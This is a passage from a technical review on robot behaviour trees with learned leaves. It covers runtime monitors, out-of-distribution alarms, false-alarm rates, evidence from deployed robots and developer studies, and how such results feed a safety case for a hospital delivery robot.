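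Engineers can also keep part of the tree fixed. Sprague and Ögren's safety lemma holds for anything that follows the safety branch, including a tree written by a language model, as long as it stays within the step limit. Engineers would review the safety branch once, and the robot's software would let the model write only what comes after it. Salfity and colleagues' format check does not require such a branch, but a contract could include one. The branch would protect people and equipment from dangers that Safe? can measure, such as a collision, but it would not prevent other mistakes, such as throwing a full cup of coffee in the bin.

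## Monitoring learned components while the agent runs

A safety branch can react only to dangers that some Condition detects. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the running agent and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It checks only the current run, so it can handle camera images, which a model checker cannot list. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), monitoring gives weaker guarantees than model checking. A fault may still occur after a long period without alarms.

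### What a monitor can observe in a tree

An engineer can monitor a learned leaf through five kinds of signal, shown here for the delivery robot:

| Signal | Sign of trouble | Available with a monolithic policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images unlike those in the training data | Yes |
| Outputs | Wheel speeds that jump between full forward and full reverse | Yes |
| Statuses and their order | Navigate! returns Success, but AtGoal? fails at the next tick | No |
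| Running time | Navigate! has returned Running for ten minutes on a two-minute route | Only for the whole task |
| Progress | The robot has come no closer to its goal for 30 seconds | Only for the whole task |

The last three depend partly or wholly on explicit control flow. Because the tree shows which leaf is active, an engineer can give each leaf its own time limit and its own measure of progress. For example, a robot's failure to get closer to its goal is a problem while Navigate! is running, but not while Recharge! is running.

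In *BT-Agent* (2026), a language model chooses among robot skills, each a fixed behaviour tree. While a physical skill runs, a Sequence rechecks at every tick whether someone has cancelled it, how long it has been running and whether its own safety conditions hold. The language model cannot turn these checks off. *LLM-HBT* (2025), a system for teams of robots, puts every failed Condition in a queue. A central program then decides whether the same robot can solve the problem or another robot should help, and extends their trees.

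### Monitors for written requirements

Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, monitored a robot that has to recharge when its battery falls below 30%. Their monitors are outside the tree and read messages between the leaves' software and components such as the battery reader. One requirement is that the battery reading never falls below 20%. Another is that the robot sets off for the charging station if the reading falls to 30% on the way to a destination.

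The group tested the monitors on three deliberate faults. In simulation, they set the battery to 10% by hand, then changed the software behind the 30% Condition so that it kept returning Success until the battery fell to 20%. On a real humanoid robot, someone used a joypad to keep steering it away from the charger until the battery fell below 20%. The monitors reported all three violations, but three demonstrations are too few to estimate a detection rate.

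The faulty Condition is the most relevant case for learned components. The monitor detected the fault because it read the battery message directly rather than relying on the Condition's status. It could check a learned battery Condition in the same way. A Condition such as "cup contains liquid" is harder to check, because the robot may have no second source of information about the cup.

These monitors also depend on the tree requesting the readings. In Ingrand's drone tree, a memory node skips the battery check during the flight to the charger. If the only battery messages were replies to that check, a monitor relying on them would receive nothing during the flight and would need to request readings itself.

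The 2021 monitors report violations, but the tree cannot react to them. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) places the monitor inside the tree. An engineer writes a requirement in linear temporal logic, and BehaVerify converts it into a Büchi automaton, a kind of state machine that accepts or rejects endless runs. The automaton can have several possible next states, so the monitor tracks every state the automaton could be in. If none is left, the requirement is broken and the verdict is "false". If one of them guarantees that the requirement will hold whatever happens next, the verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "unknown". After a violation, the tree can reset the monitor to detect the next one.

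Their example is a drone that normally flies two squares at a time over a grid. The group had already verified a slower controller that moves one square at a time, but did not want to use it all the time. One monitor raises an alarm if a two-square move would end in an obstacle. Another does so if the drone is about to reverse direction, because it could otherwise jump back and forth past its goal forever. After either alarm, the drone moves only one square.

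The group then checked the tree and its monitors together in nuXmv, because the drone could still crash if a monitor detected a danger but the tree reacted wrongly. nuXmv showed that the drone never enters an obstacle with the obstacle monitor, and found a crash without it. Proving that the drone always arrives was much harder. The proof took about 25 minutes on the easiest 9 by 9 grid, and the group did not complete it for any other grid. Some of the models were too complex for nuXmv.

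They also compared their monitors with ones from Copilot, a NASA tool. The two kinds ran at similar speeds, but Copilot's monitor reported a reversal one step late, after the drone had turned back. Of the four checkers that Serbinowska and colleagues compared in 2026, only BehaVerify and Ingrand's BT2Fiacre support runtime monitors.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

A monitor can detect a violation of an invariant such as "the battery stays above 20%" from a single reading of 19%. No finite run can prove that "the robot eventually goes to the charger" is false, since the robot might set off one tick later. Colledanchise and colleagues therefore replaced "eventually" with a deadline. When the battery reading falls to 30%, a counter starts at a number the engineer has chosen and goes down by one at each tick. If the counter reaches zero before the robot receives the command to go to the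 charger, the monitor reports an error. A short deadline causes false alarms when the robot is merely slow, while a long one lets the battery drain further before the monitor reports an error.

Sometimes an argument about progress can replace the guess. Take the drone on the 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles, whose network always chooses the same action for the same position and goal. If the drone visits a square twice before reaching its goal, it will repeat the same moves forever. There are 78 free squares, so a drone that has not arrived after 77 moves must have visited one twice. A monitor that records the visited squares can raise the alarm at the first repeat, when it is already certain that the drone would never arrive. If the network that got stuck outputs "no move", the monitor detects the repeat after one tick. The argument fails if wind can push the drone or the network has a memory.

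The reversal monitor also replaces an "eventually" requirement with one that is easier to check. Serbinowska and colleagues call it a liveness monitor, but "never reverse direction" is a safety property, because two consecutive moves can violate it. The monitor helps because this particular drone gets stuck by reversing direction. The group does not claim that the same rule would fix other trees.

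### Unfamiliar transitions in network defence

A monitor can learn what normally happens and raise an alarm when something else does, which is useful because nobody can write a formula for every unusual thing an attacker might do. In 2024, Samaddar and colleagues built such an out-of-distribution monitor for the CybORG defender. It checks transitions, each consisting of an observation, the defender's action and the next observation.

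The group ran the defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of the two standard attackers, B_line and Meander, which took about 27 hours per attacker. They stored the transitions for each attacker in a separate probabilistic neural network, which here works much like a lookup table. For a given observation and action, it lists every observation that followed in the data and its probability. The monitor raises an alarm if the new observation is not on the list, or if its probability is no higher than a threshold.

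To choose the threshold, the group ran 1,000 new episodes against each attacker and counted those with at least one alarm:

| Threshold | Meander | B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both attackers were using their usual strategies, so these are false alarms if the purpose is to detect a new strategy. The group chose a threshold of 0, so that only transitions absent from the data cause an alarm.

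The number of alarms rises so steeply because most episodes contain at least one rare transition. The data for each attacker contain a million transitions. If the probability is a share of all of them, as the group's definition suggests, a threshold of 0.00001 flags every transition that occurred ten times or fewer. A threshold of 0 can raise too few alarms, because the monitor always treats a transition as normal if it occurred even once in 10,000 episodes.

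The group then tested the monitor on RedSwitch, an attacker that changes from Meander to B_line during the episode. In the five episodes they plot, the alarm comes one step after the change. They describe detection as immediate but give no detection rate. With the tree's safe response, episodes had between zero and two unfamiliar transitions. If the attacker switched in every episode, the monitor missed the switch in the episodes that had none.

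In another test, they removed everything the defender knew about B_line, including its policy and transition data, so the attacker switched to a strategy unknown to the defender. The monitor again raised alarms promptly, but raised many more per episode because the system had no data on the states and transitions associated with B_line. An intruder who knew about the monitor might try to look normal, which B_line does not do.

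Prediction errors could provide another alarm. In the 2026 work by Samaddar and colleagues on inferring the attacker's actions, one network predicts the defender's next 52-bit observation. It is wrong about equally often against Meander and RedSwitch, but it gets two or more bits wrong in 2.67% of steps against RedSwitch, compared with 0.52% against Meander. A monitor could use the number of wrong bits to measure how unusual a situation is, although the group has not tested this.

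### An alarm's path through the tree

Suppose an engineer adds a monitor to the delivery robot as a Condition to the left of the learned leaf:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Familiar?     (the monitor)
│   └── Backup!
└── Fallback
    ├── AtGoal?
    └── Navigate!     (a neural network)
```

The robot enters a corridor where the lights are out. At the next tick Familiar? fails, so the first Fallback ticks Backup!, a hand-written controller that uses a laser scanner to drive slowly back the way the robot came. Backup! returns Running, so the Sequence stops there and Navigate! loses control of the wheels. When the robot is back in the light, Familiar? succeeds and the tick reaches Navigate! again. As in the battery tree, the root must be a Sequence without memory.

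A slow monitor has to run in the background and write its result to the blackboard. *RoboMonitor* (2026), a learned monitor for robot tasks, takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to evaluate each set of observations. At ten ticks a second, the Familiar? condition would read a result about two ticks old.

Navigate! still has the same goal, so it will probably drive into the dark corridor again. Hysteresis, which Sprague and Ögren used to stop two controllers from undoing each other's work, would only make the cycle longer. Charging a battery removes the cause of a low-battery alarm, but the corridor is still dark after Backup! runs, so Backup! has to change something else, for example by marking the corridor as closed on the map. The tree can also count the alarms on the blackboard and call a person after the third.

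The opposite problem is an alarm that never clears. If the monitor learned its transitions while Navigate! was driving, the data may contain nothing like Backup!'s slow reversing. The monitor will then flag everything Backup! does as unfamiliar, so Navigate! will never regain control. One solution is for the monitor to use only the camera images when deciding whether to switch back.

The network defender avoids this problem because its safe response is to restore the affected machine, which its ordinary policies also do. In the plotted episodes, the attacker switches at one step, the tree restores the machine at the next, and the strategy branch selects the new policy at the step after that. Transitions then look normal again. When Samaddar and colleagues removed the restore step, the defender still changed its policy, but the network kept moving into unfamiliar states. They counted unfamiliar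 transitions and did not measure the defender's score, so it is unclear how much the extra restores helped after subtracting their one-point penalties.

*RoboMonitor* provides better evidence about recovery, from a program that runs a robot's skills in order and has a prepared recovery for each failure:

| | Simulated sorting | Packing reels with a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures detected | 11 of 12 | 15 of 18 |
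| Successful recoveries | 11 of 11 | 13 of 15 |
| Trials completed | 39 | 35 |

The monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake, but with only 40 trials of each task, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as about 7% of trials.

Many agents have no safe backup. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, and a network defender that restores a server by mistake interrupts everyone using it. Even where a good backup exists, the proofs about switching to it hold only if the agent switches while the backup can still recover. An out-of-distribution alarm does not ensure this, because the situations covered by the training data need not be the ones the backup can handle. Without a backup, the tree can still slow the agent down, refuse new tasks or call a person, though a person who needs a minute to respond cannot prevent a collision two seconds away.

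### A false-alarm rate of 1% per tick

Suppose a monitor gives a false alarm on 1% of ticks when nothing is wrong, and the tree runs at 10 ticks a second. In a minute of normal operation, the monitor would give about six false alarms in 600 ticks, which would make the robot almost unusable.

A common remedy is to switch to the backup only after several alarms in a row. The table shows the effect if ticks are independent. The last two columns give the average time from the start of a real problem to the switch, for monitors that detect the problem on 90% or 50% of ticks.

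| Alarms required in a row | Average time between false switches | Delay, 90% detection | Delay, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.11 s | 0.2 s |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.23 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.37 s | 1.4 s |

Requiring three alarms seems very worthwhile with the better monitor, but with the weaker one, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 2.8 metres before the backup takes over.

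But the ticks are not independent. Two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause another. Suppose false alarms still occur at 1% of ticks, but each has a 90% chance of being followed by another. They then come in groups averaging ten ticks, at about 0.6 groups a minute. Four-fifths of the groups last at least three ticks, so the robot would switch by mistake about once every two minutes, not once every 28 hours. An engineer therefore has to measure false alarms on complete runs, because the rate per image does not show how they cluster.

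*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a recovery procedure that allows for false alarms. After an alarm, the robot first pauses and tries again. If the alarm persists, the robot moves to a random nearby position. The move may resolve a real problem, and it also gives the camera a different view, which may clear a false alarm.

### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

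An out-of-distribution monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, which may be harmless. If someone repaints a corridor, the images change but the route is just as safe. The network-defence monitor has a similar problem when its training data come from a simulator. According to a progress report on SoS-VO, an online community for security research, the Vanderbilt group also used its out-of-distribution methods to analyse differences between the CybORG simulator and the emulated network. The methods are well suited to this, but it also means that a monitor trained in the simulator may raise alarms on a real network only because the simulator was inaccurate.

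Familiar inputs can also lead to wrong actions. The drone network with 99.95% accuracy was measured on its own training examples and still got some wrong. A monitor that compared inputs with the training data would not flag those examples, even if the drone had stopped permanently. The monitor that looks for repeated squares would detect the problem because it checks the drone's progress, regardless of the training data.

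An attack can also go undetected if it produces familiar observations. Potteiger and colleagues added stealthy intrusions to CybORG that usually escape the defender's routine monitoring. If nothing else reveals such an intrusion, the defender's observation is the same as if nothing had happened, so the out-of-distribution monitor would classify the transition as ordinary and raise no alarm while the attacker took over a machine.

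## Evidence from deployed robots and from developers

Researchers built most of the trees described so far to test an idea. The claims that trees are modular and readable are about how easily someone can later extend a tree, find a fault in it or explain it to an operator. Evidence on this comes from published robot code, counts of how many changes a program needs, and a few robots built for real jobs.

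### Trees in open-source robot code

Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, searched GitHub for robot programs that used any of four popular libraries, two for behaviour trees and two for state machines. The search ran to the end of 2021. After removing copies, tutorials and coursework, they had 658 trees from 169 projects and 2,507 state machines from 620 projects, and they examined 75 of each closely. The study extends their *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), and the 75 trees they examined closely come from an earlier round of the search.

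The trees were fairly small, with an average of 26 nodes, a depth of five and three children per control node. Two-thirds of all nodes were leaves. Of the rest, 56% were Sequences, 21% Fallbacks, 16% Decorators and 7% Parallel nodes. The average state machine had nine states, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because a tree's total includes its control nodes and Conditions.

If trees are modular, developers should be able to reuse their parts. Ghzouli and colleagues looked for three kinds of reuse within each project, both of single skills and of whole tasks, such as a subtree for recharging. The table shows the share of the 75 models with each kind:

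| Kind of reuse | Skills: trees | Skills: state machines | Tasks: trees | Tasks: state machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring to the same part again in one model | 30% | 1.3% | 18% | None |
| Importing the part from a separate file | 56% | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| Copying the part and editing the copy | 16% | 20% | 48% | 29% |

In the behaviour tree of a retirement-home robot, several branches refer to a single Recharge subtree, which is how textbooks describe reuse. But developers more often copied a task and edited it. One team took its entire tree for drone parcel delivery and adapted it for route planning.

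Copying is easy when a subtree is self-contained, so the 48% partly counts in favour of trees. But someone then has to maintain every copy. Suppose a retrained Navigate! takes the delivery robot further from its dock, and an engineer raises the battery threshold to compensate. Any copy of the battery branch in another tree keeps the old threshold.

These percentages come from a small number of teams. Three of the 25 tree projects supplied 27 of the 75 trees. Ghzouli and colleagues identified 15 of the 25 projects as coming from research groups and only two as coming from companies, and could not classify the other eight. They looked at reuse only within projects, so the figures don't show whether one team can use another team's subtree. They also counted node types and copies of code, not neural networks, so the study has no figure for learned leaves.

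### How many edits a battery check takes

Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, gave a simulated robot the same skills under both kinds of program. They measured modularity by counting the edits each program needed when the robot's task changed. Adding or removing a node, a state or a connecting line counted as one edit.

Their robot drives to a cube, picks it up, drives to a delivery point and puts it down. To add a battery check to the tree, an engineer puts a new Sequence above everything else:

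```
Sequence             (new)
├── Fallback         (new)
│   ├── BatteryOK?   (new)
│   └── Recharge!    (new)
└── the existing tree
```

That makes four new nodes and four new lines, so eight edits.

The state machine has one state for each of the four actions, plus a selector state that determines where to resume after a failure. The engineer adds a Recharge state, an arrow from Recharge to itself that applies while charging continues, and an arrow back to the selector. The robot must be able to interrupt whatever it is doing, so each of the four actions and the selector also needs an arrow to Recharge. The engineer therefore adds one state and seven arrows, which is again eight edits.

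A state machine with A action states needs A + 4 edits, so the number grows with the task, while the tree never needs more than eight. For a robot that searches for five cubes, delivers them and docks, the state machine has 22 action states and needs 26 edits. The tree needs six, because it already had a Sequence at the top.

| Change | Edits to the tree | Edits to the state machine |
|---|---|---|
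| One cube: tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 |
| One cube: try a slower, safer route if the first fails | 2 | 4 |
| One cube: dock at the end | 8 | 5 |
| One cube: recharge when the battery is low | 8 | 8 |
| Five cubes: recharge when the battery is low | 6 | 26 |

Neither design has a clear advantage for the small task, and the robot behaved much the same under either program. Iovino and colleagues conclude that state machines are probably easier for short tasks in a controlled environment, and that behaviour trees are worthwhile when engineers expect to modify or reuse the program.

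The figure of 26 edits depends on how Iovino and colleagues designed the state machine. A hierarchical state machine can group states inside a larger one, so an engineer could put the whole fetching task in one outer state and draw a single "battery low" arrow from it. Iovino and colleagues also measured a hierarchical version, which needed 17 edits for the small task, but they built it to imitate the tree node by node. A conventional grouping might have brought the number of edits much closer to the tree's.

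The number of edits also doesn't measure the amount of work. The paper's pseudocode adds the arrows to Recharge in a loop, which takes a few lines however many states there are. But each state's code also has to test the battery, and the count omits that. As printed, the paper's example of such a state sends the robot to charge when the battery is *not* low. This is probably only a misprint, but an engineer could copy this kind of mistake into 22 states.

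With learned leaves, the count omits the changes that take the most work. Replacing Push in Kartašev and Ögren's box-pushing tree changes one leaf in the diagram, but engineers must then retrain Move To for the best results.

### Reading a robot's behaviour from its tree

Iovino and colleagues also measured readability by counting the elements in each graph. For the five-cube task, the tree has 153 nodes and lines, and the state machine has 114 states and arrows. Adding the battery check raises the totals to 159 and 140. By their approximate formulas, a tree with M actions has 7M − 1 elements, and a state machine has 5M + 4, plus M − 1 for each behaviour that can interrupt all the others. With one such behaviour, the state machine is smaller for any task with more than four actions. With two, the sizes are almost equal. With three or more, the tree is smaller, and its advantage grows with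 the number of actions.

Counting a diagram's parts probably doesn't capture how easy it is to read, and Iovino and colleagues acknowledge that readability is hard to quantify and often subjective. They give reasons for finding either state machines or behaviour trees easier to read. In a state machine, the arrows leaving the current state show everything that can happen next, whereas a behaviour tree can jump to a different branch at any tick, so operators need more training to follow it. But a reader can collapse a subtree into a single named node, and software can colour the nodes by status while the robot runs.

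A small example from Ghzouli and colleagues shows how much training a reader may need. It controls a health and safety inspection robot:

```
Sequence (with memory)
├── CollectWaypoints!
└── Retry (up to 10 attempts)
    └── Inverter
        └── Sequence
            ├── PopWaypoint!
            ├── MoveBase!
            └── Explore!
```

An Inverter is a Decorator that swaps Success and Failure. Each time the robot takes a waypoint from its list, drives there and explores, the inner Sequence succeeds. The Inverter turns this into Failure, so the Retry node runs the Sequence again. When the list is empty, PopWaypoint! fails and the Inverter turns this into Success, which ends the inspection.

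But the Inverter treats every failure the same way. If MoveBase! fails because a door is shut, the tree reports Success and the robot stops inspecting before it has visited the remaining waypoints. If the robot visits ten waypoints without trouble, the Retry node runs out of attempts and reports Failure. The code inside the leaves might prevent the first problem, for example if MoveBase! always returns Success, but nobody could tell that from the diagram. This matters more if MoveBase! is a neural network that fails often.

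Ghzouli and colleagues point out that much of a tree's meaning is in the Python or C++ code of its leaves, which graphical tools cannot display. They found trees written for BehaviorTree.CPP much easier to understand than those written for PyTrees, partly because BehaviorTree.CPP has a graphical editor, Groot. This comparison is based on one research team's experience rather than a test with users. In 2022 the team knew of no study of how a tree's depth affects its complexity. Neither they nor Iovino and colleagues asked people to find a fault in a robot's program or to predict what the robot would do next.

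The closest evidence on prediction comes from Izzo and colleagues, who found that experts' approval of a tree did not reliably indicate whether it would work. The experts were checking trees against written descriptions, so this is weak evidence about an operator who watches a familiar robot every day.

### Charging explosives in a mine

*Behavior Trees in Industrial Applications* (Hallen, Iovino and colleagues, 2024) describes the most informative field case, a robot that places explosives in an underground mine. Miners drill up to 100 holes in a rock face, and someone then has to stand close to the unsecured rock and fill each hole with a detonator, a booster charge and liquid explosive. The robot does this with two arms on a hydraulic boom. One arm prepares the explosives while the other inserts the hose into the hole. In 2023, the team demonstrated the whole process in a working mine,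 including charging the rock face.

The team used a state machine at the top level, with four modes: scanning the area, detecting the holes, planning and charging. Each mode runs its own tree. Operators have to approve steps, change the plan and restart the robot after a power cut, and in a single tree it would have been hard to tell the nodes that move the arms from those that request operator input. A single tree would also have needed memory nodes to resume in the right place, and the team wanted to avoid these because they hide part of the logic. Switching between modes does not require quick reactions, so the team lost little by using a state machine for it.

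Below that level, the trees seem to have been as easy to extend as their advocates claim. The team changed them constantly during development without changing the state machine. For example, if the robot cannot find a hole, it now sweeps the camera over a small area, and if the hose gets stuck, it wiggles the hose or pulls it back and tries again. The team reports that building such recoveries from existing skills took little effort.

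Hallen and colleagues are also open about what went badly:

- Repeating a cycle for every hole was awkward. They keep the holes in a queue on the blackboard, which works but is hard to read in the tree.
- They had to write every leaf from scratch and found little published advice on industrial trees.
- They warn that developers who are used to state machines tend to rely on Sequences with memory, which gives up much of a tree's ability to react.
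- Splitting skills into very small actions makes them easier to reuse but the tree larger and harder to read.

The paper does not report how many holes the robot charged, how often it failed or how long the changes took. It describes the hole detection only as computer vision, without specifying whether the detector uses a trained network. The case is good evidence that behaviour trees can be practical in a difficult industrial setting, but it can't show how well a tree works with a learned leaf.

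### Tight pegs, valves and inspection drones

In *1 kHz Behavior Tree for Self-adaptable Tactile Insertion*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a tree for a much faster job, pushing pegs and a key into tightly fitting holes with a real robot arm in a laboratory. The tree ticks 1,000 times a second. A Condition checks whether the peg is aligned with the hole. If it is, the robot pushes, and otherwise it wiggles the peg.

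An evolutionary algorithm tuned the skill's settings, such as the strength and rhythm of the wiggle, but no leaf contains a neural network. Engineers wrote the alignment Condition by hand. It contains a small state machine that uses fixed rules about position, force and speed to switch between four states: searching, stuck, unstuck and aligned. A reader of the tree sees only the word "Aligned". A neural network that replaced the state machine would have to produce an answer within a millisecond or run in the background.

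Wu and colleagues compared the tree with their earlier skill, a state machine that wiggled the peg all the way in. With 100 random groups of settings, success rose from 21% to 30%. After tuning, insertion took 1.92 seconds instead of 2.94 for one object and 0.79 instead of 1.15 for another. These are reductions of about a third, less than the "roughly 50%" in their summary. The older skill had no alignment test, however, so the gains may come entirely from the test rather than from the tree structure.

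Cloete, Merkt and Havoutis (2024) give learning a larger part in *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees*. Their tree chooses between several ways of doing a job, such as tightening a valve, by predicting which will work best, and it improves these predictions with experience. They report that the robot succeeded every time and finished up to 36% faster than their baseline. The tree learns which strategy to choose, so the result supports learning inside a tree but not learned movement.

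Some drones that inspect structures also use behaviour trees. Serbinowska and colleagues (2025) list them among serious applications of trees, citing work by Rocamora and colleagues. They do not describe any faults or say whether any part of the drones' trees was learned. Their list shows that trees have spread to demanding jobs, but not how well they work there.

None of these cases shows that a neural network ran in a leaf on a working site. The learned leaves in the earlier experiments mostly ran in simulators and laboratories. It is still unclear how well trees with learned leaves work over months of routine use, with changing staff and several rounds of retraining.

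### Which projects choose trees, and which get published

More field reports alone would not give a fair comparison of trees and state machines, because engineers do not choose between them at random. If they follow Iovino and colleagues' advice, they will use state machines for short, fixed tasks and trees for large ones that they expect to change. Trees could then need more maintenance than state machines even if they make each change easier. The mining team divided a single robot's program this way. Its trees changed often and its state machine never did, but that could be due to the different jobs as much as to the different designs.

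The popularity of behaviour trees is also a poor guide to their merits. Ghzouli and colleagues found that the use of the two tree libraries grew almost tenfold between 2018 and 2021. They suggest this is partly because the ROS 2 navigation software adopted trees as its main way of customising a robot. A developer who needs that software gets a behaviour tree with it, whether or not a tree suits the task.

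Failed projects are also less likely to appear in print, because a company that gives up on behaviour trees has little reason to write a paper about it and may never put its code on GitHub. Most published accounts come from the people who built the system. In the mining case, they worked for the robot's manufacturer or a university partner, and two of them also took part in the comparison that counted edits.

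An experiment could remove much of this bias. Researchers could randomly assign developers to maintain the same robot with either a tree or a well-designed hierarchical state machine, give them all the same series of changes to make, and record the time taken and the faults introduced. One change should be to install a retrained network that reports success in slightly different situations from the old one, to test whether developers notice a problem that doesn't show in the diagram.

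## From separate results to a safety case

Suppose a hospital wants to let a delivery robot drive through its corridors. A proof about one branch of the robot's tree, a model checker's result and a monitor's detection rate each provide part of the evidence needed to judge whether that is safe. Engineers combine such results in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Some regulators require one, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the UK nuclear industry as an example.

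A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the robot stops before it touches anyone". The argument divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to support it. Evidence, such as a proof or a test report, supports the smallest claims. The context describes where and how people will use the robot. A case that is sound in one building may fail in another.

### A small case for a delivery robot

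Take a robot with this tree:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── PathClear?    (a neural network)
│   └── Backup!
└── Fallback
    ├── AtGoal?
    └── Navigate!     (a neural network)
```

PathClear? examines camera images and should return Failure whenever a person ahead is within two metres. Backup! is hand-written and brakes to a halt. The context is a set of corridors with dry, level floors, where the robot drives at up to 1 metre per second and people walk at up to 1.5.

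The main claim, that the robot has stopped before it touches anyone ahead of it, is supported by a calculation. Suppose the camera, the network and the tree together need 0.3 seconds to start the brakes. A robot and a person approaching each other at full speed get 0.75 metres closer in that time. During the half second of braking that follows, the robot rolls another 0.25 metres and the person walks 0.75. The total is 1.75 metres, which leaves 25 centimetres between them. If people jog at 2 metres per second, the total rises to 2.15 metres and the argument fails, even though the robot is unchanged.

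| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When PathClear? fails, Navigate! loses control in the same tick | Search of every state in a model of the tree | Model checking |
| The robot never exceeds 1 metre per second | Tests of a speed limiter outside the network | Engineering test |
| Backup! stops the robot within 0.25 metres | Calculation, and braking tests on the real floor | Proof and test |
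| Braking starts within 0.3 seconds | Timing with all programs running | Measurement |
| People come into view before they are within two metres | Trial drives with the current Navigate! | Field trial |
| PathClear? misses at most one person in 1,000 | Encounters with people, checked by hand | Statistical test |
| Light and camera quality stay within the tested range | Alarms during operation | Runtime monitor |
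| PathClear? will miss no more people next year than in the tests | None | |

The last claim has no evidence because it concerns people and scenes that nobody has recorded yet. The monitor helps a little, but only with images that look unfamiliar.

The claim about one person in 1,000 is also hard to support. At 95% confidence, it requires about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and ten images of the same person count as one encounter. If the robot meets 200 people a day, a miss rate of one in 1,000 still means a miss every five days on average. Most people would step aside, but a hospital would probably want a second safeguard, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot independently of the network. Hawkins and colleagues allow less strict requirements on a learned component when one without machine learning provides redundancy.

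This safety case depends mostly on the learned Condition and very little on how well Navigate! drives. The speed limiter works with any network, as does the step limit in Sprague and Ögren's proof.

### Finding what could go wrong

A safety case can cover only the hazards that have been identified. Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment*, used a behaviour tree to help compile a list of hazards. They applied failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail, what would follow and what would prevent or detect the failure. In their version, the parts are the tree's nodes, and the answers go into the tree editor, where the programmer will see them.

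Five practitioners from four companies tried the method in hour-long sessions, using the example of a robot that picks parts for an assembly line. None had used behaviour trees before. The results suggest that an explicit tree helps people understand the task and spot failures early, though the participants had trouble choosing how detailed the tree should be. No comparison group worked without a tree, so the study cannot show how many extra hazards the tree revealed. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to use behaviour trees for safety risk assessment.

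Analysing components one at a time can miss hazards that arise between them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses a complementary method, systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly. Behaviour trees with learned leaves need both this method and component-by-component analysis.

### A leaf that reports Success falsely

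Suppose the robot has to take a tray of medicine from a shelf:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── HoldingTray?
│   └── GraspTray!    (a neural network)
└── DriveAway!
```

HoldingTray? fails, so the tick reaches GraspTray!. The gripper misses the tray, but the network returns Success. The Fallback therefore succeeds and DriveAway! starts. At the next tick, HoldingTray? fails again, GraspTray! wrongly returns Success again, and the robot drives another step. The robot leaves without the medicine even though HoldingTray? correctly failed at every tick.

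Colledanchise and Ögren recommend pairing an Action with a Condition in this way, to make clear what counts as success and to skip work that is already done. But the Condition comes before the Action, so it cannot override the status the Action returns. A second check has to follow GraspTray! in a Sequence. *Meta-Modeling of Assembly Contingencies and Planning for Repair* (2021) uses this arrangement. In one example, its PickUp Action completes the movement without gripping the object, and a separate Condition, VerifyGrasp, then returns Failure.

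The check itself needs evidence, especially if it is another network. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model to judge from images whether a robot had completed its task. On 268 new attempts by the same model of robot, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Chen also measured how well it ranked successes above failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.993 on the familiar robot model but 0.890 on attempts from unfamiliar laboratories or robots. Before the extra training, the vision-language model had scored 0.900 on those unfamiliar attempts. A safety case for a new robot therefore cannot use the 95.2% figure as evidence.

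Some failures are also hard to see. According to *FailBench* (2026), vision-language models judge reliably when they can tell the outcome from which object moved, but perform close to chance when it depends on physical contact. None exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on contact-heavy assembly tasks. Other sensors may help. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025) combines several kinds of sensor data in its Conditions to confirm each step of a chemistry task before the next begins.

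### A Condition that misreads the world

A person in a dark coat stands in front of a dark door. When the robot is two metres away, PathClear? returns Success, so the first Fallback tries no further children and Navigate! keeps driving. The same happens at 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres. Backup! would have stopped the robot, but it never receives a tick.

A broken sensor can have the same effect, depending on how the designer words the Condition. *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (2024) gives the example of a Condition called dangerNearby, which returns Failure both when there is no danger and when its sensors are broken. In either case, the robot carries on with its task. PathClear? is the safer wording because a crash that returns Failure then triggers Backup!, but it does not protect against a working network that gives a wrong output with high confidence.

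*Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (2020) lets a Condition return Running when the answer is unknown. If PathClear? returned Running, an ordinary Fallback would stop there, so neither Backup! nor Navigate! would run, and the robot might have no command. The design also includes a control node called Skipper, which moves on to the next child when one returns Running.

### Interrupted leaves and shared parts

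Pre-emption can itself be dangerous. Suppose Navigate! is taking the robot into a lift. A passenger inside shifts forward to 1.9 metres from the robot, PathClear? returns Failure, and Backup! brakes. The robot is left standing in the doorway as the doors close, even though every component worked correctly. A flag that forbids interruption in doorways would get the robot out of the doorway, but by driving it towards the passenger. It is better to check for enough room before entering, or to give Backup! a separate rule for reversing out.

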